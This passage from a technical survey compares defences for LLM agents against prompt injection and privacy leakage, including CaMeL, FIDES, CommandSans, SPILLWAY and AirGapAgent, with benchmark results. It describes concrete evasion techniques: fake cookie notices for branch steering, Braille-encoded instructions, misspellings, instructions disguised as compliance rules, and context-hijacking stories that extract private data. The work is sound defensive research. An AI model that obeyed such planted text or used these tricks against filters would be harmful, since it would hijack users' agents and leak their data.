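The design gives two guarantees. Untrusted data cannot add or reorder tool calls, because the program is written before the data arrives and the quarantined model can only fill in the program's variables. The interpreter also checks every call, so no value can reach a tool in breach of a policy. Both guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy and the interpreter is correct. The second also depends on having the right policies, which CaMeL's designers admit are a burden to write and maintain. An observer may still learn something from whether a check passes, as the retry loop that Garby and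 colleagues found shows.

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, meaning that it stops the benchmark's attacks. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed only 49. In 22 others the program did not do what the user wanted, and a policy blocked the remaining 26. Nobody was there to approve the blocked actions, so with a real user CaMeL would probably have completed more tasks, but with more interruptions.

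CaMeLoT is a successor that inspects the program before running it. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states, and a model checker tests every path through the diagram against a set of rules. The rules can cover the whole run. For example, they might require an agent that responds to security alerts to get approval before it disconnects a computer, and to close every incident ticket it opens. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of the failure and can revise the program before any tool has run.

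Nikolaou and colleagues made seven unsafe versions of a safe program for handling alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies cannot easily express. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo, because the others depend on facts that emerge during the run, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT therefore adds to CaMeL's checks and cannot replace them.

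### FIDES and labels on what the model has read

In Microsoft's FIDES, the planner, which is the model that chooses the tool calls, picks one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance, and the system tracks what the planner has seen. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

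When a tool returns something that would make the planner's context less trusted, FIDES hides it behind a handle. It does this field by field. The planner might see an email's date while the subject and body stay hidden. It can then do one of three things with a hidden value:

- It can pass the handle to another tool without looking at the text.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the text, and store the answer behind a new handle.
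- It can open the handle and read the text. Its context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES restricts what it can do from then on.

A schema can restrict the quarantined model's answer, for example to yes or no. Costa and colleagues include the answer's type in its label, so a policy can treat a yes/no answer from an untrusted email more leniently than a paragraph from the same email. Suppose the user wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The planner reads a single yes/no answer, so the emails influence its choice by one bit. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a value hidden from the planner, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

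Most of the protection comes from two policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. In the support agent, anything derived from the log would carry a label restricting it to company staff, and the second policy would stop the agent from posting it on a public tracker. This would protect the key but also block the error message. If the designer required only one of the two policies to hold, the agent could file the report because the decision to file it was trusted, but the report could then contain the key unless a policy also restricted its text.

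The formal guarantee for confidentiality is explicit secrecy, which means that no secret value can flow directly to a place where an outsider may see it. This is weaker than noninterference, because an outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent used and in what order. Costa and colleagues accepted the weaker guarantee because noninterference would be too restrictive for a useful agent. Explicit secrecy follows from the rule for combining labels and the check before every tool call. It relies on correct labels, trustworthy tools and a trustworthy user.

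### What the AgentDojo results measure

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against a standard AgentDojo attack that names the tools the agent should misuse. The attack succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent. When FIDES ran with its policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could open a handle, read the planted text and act on it. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded. A stricter agent that could pass handles but never open them also stopped every attack, without any policies.

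The researchers reached these zeros after reading the transcripts and discounting three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successful against FIDES with policies. One reason for discounting an attack was that the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message with no link in it. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policies, though an attacker may still have had some influence. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company labelling its own data has no such list of attacks. The test left out constrained answers, which few of the tasks needed.

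The drawback is easier to see. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The first three columns come from Costa and colleagues, and the last comes from the rerun by Nikolaou and colleagues.

| Type of task | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, policies but no handles | FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
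| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 28.6% |

FIDES is hard to compare with CaMeL because the two were tested with different models. With GPT-4o, the average score across the four types of task falls from about 84% with no defence to 42% with policies alone, and adding FIDES's handles raises it to 50%. FIDES therefore recovers only about a fifth of the loss. With o1, a reasoning model from the same period, its lead over the agent with policies alone was 16 percentage points, compared with 8 for GPT-4o. Many of GPT-4o's failures came from confusing the names of handles, which newer models should do less often.

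### Types that cannot hold an instruction

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* builds the whole gate from constrained answers, which are optional in FIDES. The quarantined agent may send the acting agent whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list vetted by the designer. It can combine these into records and short lists, but it cannot send free text. The argument is that an instruction needs words, and only words the designer wrote can get through.

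The researchers built three agents to test this. A shopping agent must consider customer reviews, any of which may contain an injection. The quarantined agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The acting agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews, so a single hostile review has little effect. A scheduling agent receives the other person's preferred times as choices from a fixed set of slots.

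The third agent fixes software bugs, which is much harder without reading the bug report. The quarantined agent reads the report, explores the code and returns a category of bug, an estimate of the difficulty and a list of suspicious places, each identified by a file number and line numbers. A separate planner turns this record into three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the original report, returns only the number of the best plan. The acting agent then makes the repair.

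| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, without and with the gate | Attacks successful, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% and 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% and 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |

The first two agents lost no performance, because a few scores or time slots contain almost everything the decision depends on. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes even with a much stronger model, which the researchers attribute to the loss of the explanations people write in bug reports. They did not run AgentDojo, so these figures are not comparable with those for FIDES and CaMeL.

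Restricting the quarantined agent's output to certain types prevents injection but not disclosure. The designers limit the length of lists so that nobody can spell out text in numbers, but a single integer of unlimited size could still reveal the support customer's key. If the quarantined agent can see secrets, the numbers it returns must also be limited to a narrow range, like the shopping agent's scores.

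### False values in permitted fields

None of these designs ensures that the quarantined model's output is accurate. The output can include a meeting request that isn't in the email, or a score of 10 for a fake product. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* excludes such deception from its definition of prompt injection but acknowledges that it can do harm. In the bug-fixing agent, a dishonest report might lead the quarantined agent to list a working security check as a logic flaw. The acting agent might then weaken the check without ever reading an instruction from the attacker.

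*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related attack, called branch steering, on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The researchers adapted CaMeL so that the privileged model writes a plan with many branches, and a quarantined model that sees the screen answers the questions that decide between them. Plans for web browsing usually include a step such as "if there is a cookie notice, dismiss it", so the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model took it for a real one, and the agent, following its plan exactly, clicked on it and was sent to a site of the attacker's choosing.

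The researchers left out CaMeL's policies because the same click command can log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen, so there is little for a policy to check. They instead tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but versions of their attacks got past both defences.

Branch steering can only trigger actions that the plan already contains. A plan to look up a train time contains no bank transfer, so a false answer cannot cause one. This protection is weaker when the permitted actions are more general. "Click wherever the quarantined model points" gives an attacker much more room than "file a report in our tracker".

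### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

An agent asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list can't plan its tool calls without reading the list. Costa and colleagues call such a task data dependent, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls and final answer would work for all possible data. They count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data dependent, but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES usually blocks these, as it should, because it can't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from a stranger's request for money.

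A plan can allow for different cases if the designer or the privileged model specifies them in advance, but this becomes laborious as the environment gets less predictable. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo contained about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on average. Their programs for operating a computer needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and around half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

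They nevertheless conclude that many computer tasks are less data dependent than they look, since routines such as dismissing notices or retrying a failed click recur across tasks. They report that the split agent keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, which assumes that someone can always identify the successful attempt. With one attempt, the share was 28%. The choice of planning model made a large difference, so these numbers may rise as models improve.

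The support agent's task fits a fixed plan, since only the contents of the report's fields vary.

### Lost usefulness and the designers' replies

*Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, excludes designs like CaMeL from its attack because the agent chooses its actions before it sees untrusted data. It also says that these designs sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this loss of flexibility. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, so developers should build narrower agents that can.

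In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), from the group behind FIDES, argue that the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents is unfair, because benchmarks let an undefended agent act without supervision, whereas commercial agents such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before doing anything consequential. They instead counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking the user for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account, finished 59.1%.

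This is a good argument for companies that would otherwise rely on approvals, because people readily click "OK". It is weaker where the alternative is an unsupervised agent that sometimes gets hijacked. Prudentia also asks fewer questions partly because one question can cover several actions. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the whole email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user carelessly endorses a malicious email, the agent will trust every instruction in it. The researchers assumed that people would approve harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, but did not test this with users.

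Running costs vary widely between designs. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer tasks, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as an undefended agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history. Running the quarantined model locally may save money. Willison notes that this model has the easier job, so a small one on the user's own machine could do it, and the company that supplies the privileged model would never see the private data.

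Setting these systems up is probably a bigger obstacle to adoption. Somebody has to label the data, write the policies and choose the schema, and the bug-fixing agent's schema took considerable testing to get right. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he still struggles with access policies and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about them. Kolluri and colleagues answer that FIDES's two basic policies are enough for most practical situations. That would leave fewer policies to write, but somebody would still have to label the data, and a wrong label undermines every policy that uses it. All three successors, CaMeLoT, Prudentia and the computer-use version of CaMeL, are research systems that their developers tested on benchmarks. In their 2026 paper, Kolluri and colleagues still describe commercial agents from OpenAI, Anthropic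 and GitHub as relying on human confirmation.

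## Controlled experiments on removing injected instructions

The designs in the previous section keep untrusted text away from the acting model altogether. A milder approach filters out any planted instructions, then lets the model read the rest. The agent can still use the explanations people write in emails and bug reports, but its safety depends on the filter finding the instructions.

Since 2025, researchers have tested many such filters in simulated accounts. Nearly all of them run at every tool call of a single agent, so the results are only indirect evidence about a gate between two phases.

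### A model that rewrites what tools return

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two filters, each a language model with a short prompt. Before the agent calls a tool, the Minimizer receives the user's request, a description of the tool and the arguments the agent wants to pass, such as the recipient and body of an email, and returns only what the tool needs. After the call, the Sanitizer receives the user's request and the tool's output, and rewrites the output to remove any text meant to make the agent do something unrelated to the request. Neither filter needs training, and the researchers did not adjust the Sanitizer's prompt for particular models or benchmarks.

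The table gives their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Injection detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack and also helped the agent finish more of the user's tasks while under attack, since a hijacked agent often abandons them. The detector, which blocks suspicious output instead of cleaning it, did worse on all three measures. CaMeL, which also let no attacks through, had a quoted benign utility of 53.60%.

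The Minimizer mostly helps when an attacker wants the agent to send out private data that the tool doesn't need. Adding it to the Sanitizer lowered benign utility by about 16 points and stopped no further attacks, because the Sanitizer had already stopped them all. The Minimizer also invented data. In one task, the agent tried to look up the prices of four hotels, and the Minimizer replaced all four names with famous hotels such as the Ritz in Paris, on the grounds that the user had asked for high ratings. A gate that uses a language model to remove data should probably have program code check that the model has added nothing.

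The loss of utility from the Sanitizer is less certain than the table suggests. A breakdown by type of task in the same paper averages to a benign utility of 67.68%, which would make the loss about 15 points instead of 9. Utility fell most on Slack tasks, from 92% to 60%. The researchers looked at nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer on, and attributed only two of those failures to the Sanitizer. In the other seven, the information was still there and the agent made a mistake. But the agent failed these tasks less often without the Sanitizer, so the changed text may have caused some of those mistakes.

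The filter also takes time. Without attacks, a full run of AgentDojo took 511 seconds undefended and 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer.

The result also holds with models other than GPT-4o. When Llama 3.3 70B, another 2024 model, did the rewriting for a GPT-4o agent, 0.68% of attacks succeeded. When the whole system ran on Qwen3 8B, a small open model from 2025, the Sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 20.96% to 0.59%. Almost any language model seems able to spot AgentDojo's standard attacks easily when that is its only task.

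### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that such good results were partly due to the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted instruction replaces the information the agent needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attack overwrites the amount and the account number. An agent cannot then pay the bill even if it resists the attack, and a filter cannot restore the missing details.

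Some of AgentDojo's scoring is also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The scoring code checks that Alice has received exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the summary but also follows an injected instruction to message Alice fails the user's task. Whether this is too strict depends partly on definition, because AgentDojo's designers wanted utility under attack to count only runs without side effects. After the researchers corrected both kinds of problem, the utility under attack of an undefended GPT-4o agent rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

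Agent Security Bench, another popular test, had a more serious fault. The agent plans a task in at least two steps and picks tools for each one, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. But the benchmark added the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent had picked it. If an agent assessing an investment chose only a source of market data, its plan could still include a tool for loan fraud. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues instead let the agent choose freely from a list that still contained the attacker's tools, attack success against undefended GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

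The correction had much less effect on Llama 3.3 70B, where attack success fell only from 62.58% to 52.92%. That model tended to call every available tool, which gave it a perfect usefulness score because the benchmark checks only which tools the agent called and returns the same canned output whatever the agent asks.

These faults change how effective a defence looks. On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer lowered attack success against GPT-4o by about 51 percentage points. On the corrected version, it lowered it by less than 7 points, from 9.25% to 2.58%, though it prevented roughly three quarters of the successful attacks in both cases. The researchers recommend against using Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent in future evaluations. InjecAgent, a third benchmark, does not measure usefulness, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

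### Deleting instructions word by word

A language model that cleans text can itself follow injected instructions. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to mark the instructions in an email. The email included an instruction to skip certain passages, and GPT-4 skipped them.

Their own filter, CommandSans, is a much smaller model that can only classify text and cannot follow instructions. It checks each token of a tool's output and deletes those it labels as part of an instruction to an AI system. It doesn't try to decide whether an instruction is malicious, because the researchers reason that data should not contain any commands to the agent. It leaves in instructions to people, such as an email asking its recipient to pay an invoice by Friday or a bug report telling developers to choose Export and wait for the error.

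Das and colleagues trained the filter on 4,000 harmless examples in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions to AI systems. For an extended version, they added about 5,400 invented tool outputs, many with attacks inserted. The table shows how both versions performed against AgentDojo's standard attack.

| Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, basic version | Attack success, extended version | Benign utility, undefended and extended |
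|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.67% | 5.80% | 3.48% | 69.07% and 77.32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.95% | 1.16% | 0.74% | 88.66% and 84.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 2.53% | 0.84% | 79.38% and 74.23% |

Benign utility rose or fell by four to eight of the 97 tasks, which may be due to chance. The filter seems to impair the agent less than the Sanitizer does, and a small model adds little delay.

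The 3.48% here is not directly comparable with the Sanitizer's zero because the two papers calculate their averages differently. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give each of the four types of task equal weight, whereas Das and colleagues give equal weight to each attack. Most of those attacks are on office tasks, where they succeed less often. The undefended rate of 34.67% would be 47.2% if each type of task had equal weight.

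Another comparison supports the decision not to look for malice. Das and colleagues trained a similar filter to delete only malicious text, and with GPT-4o it still left attack success at 21.92%. The two filters were trained on different examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this decision, but the gap in results is large.

The conference abstract of *CommandSans* reports a 7- to 19-fold reduction in attack success across five benchmarks, but those factors come from AgentDojo. On BIPIA, a benchmark with less formulaic attacks, the basic version cut attack success about fourfold, from 57.1% to 13.8%, and the extended version only halved it. Neither version made much difference on BIPIA's questions about program code, because the filter deleted the instructions but left the attacker's code in the text. Any filter that removes only instructions has this limit, since harmful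 content does not have to be phrased as an instruction.

*PARSE* (2026), a paper on a rival filter for professional documents, suggests that CommandSans may also delete too much from documents whose ordinary prose sounds like commands, such as contracts full of "shall". It presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody had tested CommandSans on such documents.

### Attackers who adapt

All these results come from attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can change an attack after seeing it fail. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports an early, small test of this on AgentDojo, with a Llama 3 8B agent and a model-based detector. None of 16 standard attacks succeeded, but five did after an optimiser adjusted them to this defence.

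Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked their own Sanitizer in three stages, using only AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The benchmark's attack never worked, so they tried seven templates that present the instruction as routine data, which succeeded in 12.5% of cases. For the remaining cases, a language model rewrote the attack over ten rounds with feedback from the defence, which raised the total to 30%. PromptArmor, a filter that detects suspicious passages and removes them, let through 75.5%. The researchers describe the successes against the Sanitizer as limited, which is fair in comparison with PromptArmor, but an attacker who can send a company several emails needs only one of them to work.

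Two of the successful attacks show how a rewriting model fails. In one, a web page contained an obvious injection next to a second instruction labelled as verified by the user. The Sanitizer removed the obvious injection but kept the second instruction. Its stated reason was that the instruction looked like legitimate information about the user. In the other attack, the instruction was written in Braille characters. The Sanitizer flagged the Braille as possibly hiding something, then transcribed it into plain English, and the agent booked the attacker's chosen hotel.

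Das and colleagues invited experts to attack an email agent protected by CommandSans. The experts, who had the source code and could see which parts of each email the filter had deleted, succeeded 2.82% of the time, compared with 34.37% with the filter off. Most of the successes came from misspelling words so that the filter missed them, and the researchers trained the extended version partly to resist this. One attack in about 360 got through by describing what the attacker wanted as another organisation's compliance rule, with no direct instruction to the agent. The extended version does not stop this attack either. Attacks succeeded against the extended version 1.69% of the time overall, but people had designed them against the basic version.

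The largest study of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success close to zero. The researchers chose the most promising attack method for each defence, such as training a model to write attacks or having one repeatedly mutate the best attacks so far, and set no tight limit on computing power. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. More than 500 people also competed to break some of them. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every scenario.

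This tests whether a determined attacker can break a defence, and it exaggerates what an ordinary attacker would achieve. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a weaker attacker, who does not know which defence the agent uses and sees only whether an attack worked. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyses the attempts so far, suggests possible reasons they failed and writes a new one, for only six rounds. Each attempt has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker would not know what the user would ask.

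| Defence | Tested by | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer (Slack tasks only) | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard, a detector | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a detector | Ma and colleagues | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a model that cleans text | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% | 6.4% |
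| Spotlighting, which marks off tool output | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |

The figures from Ma and colleagues are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. Both studies tested PIGuard, and its results illustrate how little a single rate means. It let through nothing from the fixed benchmark, 28% from an attacker with six tries, and 71% from Nasr and colleagues, whose search had access to the detector's confidence score. The agents also differed, so the attacker's effort and information may not explain the whole increase.

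A low attack success rate can also have little to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5, so any filter placed in front of that model would seem to work. Most experiments in this section used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models are harder to fool, so the absolute rates would probably be lower today. But attackers can also use better models, and Ma and colleagues expect their method to work better as the model that writes the attacks improves.

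Attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the user specifies the whole action, names the action but leaves details such as the amount to be looked up, or gives only an open-ended instruction such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. If the user has told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, an attacker can write an injection as an ordinary entry in that document, with nothing unusual for a filter to detect. This is a point in favour of splitting agents into phases, because the support agent's action phase always does the same thing, so planted text that reads like a plausible extra job should stand out.

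An attack success rate of zero on a fixed benchmark therefore shows that a filter detects that benchmark's attacks. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

Nasr and colleagues did not test any systems that track where each value came from. Ma and colleagues tested two, CaMeL and the newer ROPE, and found that both held up much better, because rewording an instruction does not change its origin. Several of these researchers also built ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome. CaMeL reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models.

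### Checking the target by fixed rules

The target check in SPILLWAY, the system by Lim and colleagues, does not depend on recognising an attack. SPILLWAY combines this check with a filter, and in outline the whole system works like this:

1. When a tool that only reads data returns a result, program code records the addresses, accounts and names that arrive in fields meant for them.
2. A sanitiser made of fixed rules replaces anything that looks like an instruction to the agent with a placeholder, and keeps the removed text as evidence.
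3. When the agent proposes an action, code refuses to give access to anyone the user has not named, and refuses any deletion the user has not asked for.
4. The code allows the action if the user named every target. It also accepts a target that a tool returned in a proper field, provided that the same address or name does not appear in free text.
5. Fixed rules can clear some other targets, such as an address in a document that the user told the agent to consult.
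6. For most remaining refusals, code asks a separate language model whether the user's task implies this recipient and whether the user asked for this action and content. Both answers must be yes. The code never asks about a target that appears in the removed text.
7. The code refuses everything else and tells the agent to try again with values from the user's request.

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo's four types of task with three models, GPT-4o-mini and two open models from the Qwen3 family. The standard attack never succeeded against SPILLWAY in 2,847 attempts, compared with an average success rate of 30.5% against an undefended agent. SPILLWAY lowered the agent's benign utility slightly, from 54.0% to 52.2%, and raised its utility under attack from 41.7% to 47.4%. It added less than one model call per task.

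This zero should be interpreted with care, because one of the sanitiser's rules removes any text inside the markers that AgentDojo's standard attack puts around its instructions, so the sanitiser already fits the attack it was tested on. But the researchers also ran the target check with the smaller Qwen3 model, without the sanitiser or the second model, and still no attack reached its target. The sanitiser mainly helps the agent make progress on the user's task, since an agent that never reads the planted instruction does not use turns proposing forbidden actions.

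The sanitiser also protects against the second model's mistakes. Without it, the second model approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. When the sanitiser was used, it removed the text containing the account number, so the code never asked the model to approve the payment.

Lim and colleagues then tried attacks from PISmith, a system that trains a language model to write injections. These succeeded 56.8% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent and 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY. With SPILLWAY, the agent finished only 26.3% of the user's tasks. More importantly, they replayed texts that PISmith had already written and did not let it learn from SPILLWAY's refusals. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, this is still a test with fixed attacks, though much better ones.

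None of 389 attacks replayed from AutoDojo succeeded, but those attacks had been evolved to beat a different defence, and Lim and colleagues had used four of them while writing their rules. On attacks they had held back, the success rate was 1.4% in one set and zero in another.

A better reason to expect the target check to last is that an attacker who can write only free text cannot add an address to the list of permitted targets. An adaptive attacker would instead attack the rules in step 5 or the model in step 6, and Lim and colleagues name both as subjects for future adaptive tests.

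They also gave the attacker control of a proper field by sending the malicious emails from the attacker's own address. SPILLWAY let none of the 126 attacks through, but only one of them had worked on the undefended agent. The check stopped that one because the attacker had repeated the address in the body of the email, which a more careful attacker might not do.

SPILLWAY's guarantee covers only targets. It does not cover injected content sent to a legitimate recipient, injected text in the agent's answer to the user, or information that leaks through the agent's choice of permitted actions. It also assumes that tools fill each field with what it is supposed to contain. SPILLWAY's main score counts only attacks that reach a target the user never named, but no attacks succeeded against it on AgentDojo's broader measure either.

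### From every tool call to a single gate

None of these experiments placed a filter between an analysis phase and an action phase. A gate there would run once per task instead of after every tool call, so its designer could use a slower or more thorough check.

The text would also be different, because the analysis model has already rewritten it and may have dropped or rephrased the planted instruction. A paraphrase would probably lack the odd markers and forged headings that SPILLWAY's sanitiser looks for, and an attacker who had taken over the analysis model could use it to help disguise the instruction. A designer who wants to use one of these filters as the researchers tested it should therefore run it on the raw material before the analysis phase, as well as at the gate.

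Most of these filters also ignore secrets. The Sanitizer's prompt tells it not to remove personal or sensitive information, because the agent might need it. In the support agent, it would probably delete the planted forum advice and leave the customer's key in place. CommandSans would also keep the key, since a key is not an instruction. SPILLWAY would let the key through in a report to the company's own tracker. Only the Minimizer looks for data that a tool does not need, and it relies on a language model's judgement to do so.

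SPILLWAY's target check is the easiest part to reuse, but it needs one change. A summary mixes addresses from proper fields with addresses from free text, and the gate cannot distinguish between them. Program code would have to record the permitted targets as the tools return their results, then pass that list to the gate separately, without letting the analysis model write to it.

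## Controlled experiments on passing only the personal data a task needs

A filter that catches every planted instruction can still let the support customer's key through, because it doesn't decide which personal data the agent should pass on. That problem arises even when nobody is attacking. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave 20 everyday requests to three language models from 2024. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included private details that the tool did not need. In one example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the name and address of a cancer hospital, though the city would be enough. Telling the models to minimise private data helped GPT-4o most, but 36% of its calls still contained too much. For Llama 3.3, the rate fell only from 81% to 76%.

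### When a disclosure is appropriate

The same user would give the hospital's name to a taxi driver, so it is not a secret in every situation. Most research on this problem starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) write in *AirGapAgent* that judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, what activity it serves and on what terms the recipient gets it, such as a promise of confidentiality. A change in any of these can change whether the flow is appropriate. For example, a list of medications can go to a doctor's office but not to a restaurant taking a booking.

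A gate's rules therefore have to fit the recipient and the purpose, which a fixed list of sensitive words cannot do. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of what agents look up during a task, counts an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. This excludes details that only confirm something or add background. *PrivacyPeek* recommends that the workflow's owner set these limits with someone such as a privacy reviewer, without the agent's input. By this test, the support company's developers do not need the customer's region or trade, and they need her plan only if the fault depends on it.

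### Passing or blocking each item whole

Bagdasarian and colleagues built a simple gate of this kind. They gave an agent a fictional user's data as 26 labelled fields, such as age and allergies, and had an outside party ask for them one at a time during a task like booking a restaurant. In an attack they call context hijacking, the outside party invents a situation that would justify sharing the data. One version claims aliens have invaded and the agent must reveal everything to save the Earth. An agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the data it should have withheld when the questions were plain, but only 45% when they included such a story.

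AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. Before the conversation starts, a minimiser reads the user's task and data and selects the fields the task needs. A second model then talks to the outside party. It receives only those fields, so it cannot reveal the others, whatever the outside party tells it. If the outside party has a good reason to request more data, the agent can ask the user.

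With this design, Gemini Ultra withheld 97% of the private data under the same attack. Without an attack, the design reduced the share of legitimate questions the agent answered correctly from 99% to 89%. The design also helped GPT-4, but GPT-4 withheld only 87% under attack because its minimiser let more data through.

The minimiser needs a precise description of the task. When it received only the general area, such as "recommendations", and not the user's request for a film for tonight, the protected share fell from 97% to 69%, even without any hijacking. One field can also reveal another, since an email address often contains a name. A bigger limitation is that the minimiser passes each field whole or not at all, which suits a structured list of fields better than a mailbox.

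### Data that is useful but too detailed

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gives the example of an email between a couple buying a home. The email mentions how many bedrooms they need, what they both earn, a father's promotion and an appointment at a fertility clinic. An estate agent needs to know only the number of bedrooms and roughly what the couple can afford. Blocking the email would withhold both facts, and passing it on in full would also reveal everything else.

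Their benchmark, ConVerse, tests how assistants handle such material. An assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar and records negotiates with an outside agent about travel, a home or insurance. The benchmark has 12 users and 864 attacks. In 611 attacks, the outside agent tries to extract private details. In the other 253, called security attacks, it tries to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, for example by cancelling insurance cover or buying an unwanted extra. The attacks sound like ordinary business. For example, one travel agent recommends good places to climb and dive, then asks for the user's medical insurance number and calls this standard protocol for risky activities.

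ConVerse sorts the private data by its relation to the task. Some is unrelated, such as an employer's name when the task is planning a holiday. Some is related but still private, such as the dates of past trips. The rest is useful to the task, but the assistant should share it only in a coarser form. If the user's parents-in-law visit every month from Vancouver, an estate agent needs to know only that the home should have room for guests.

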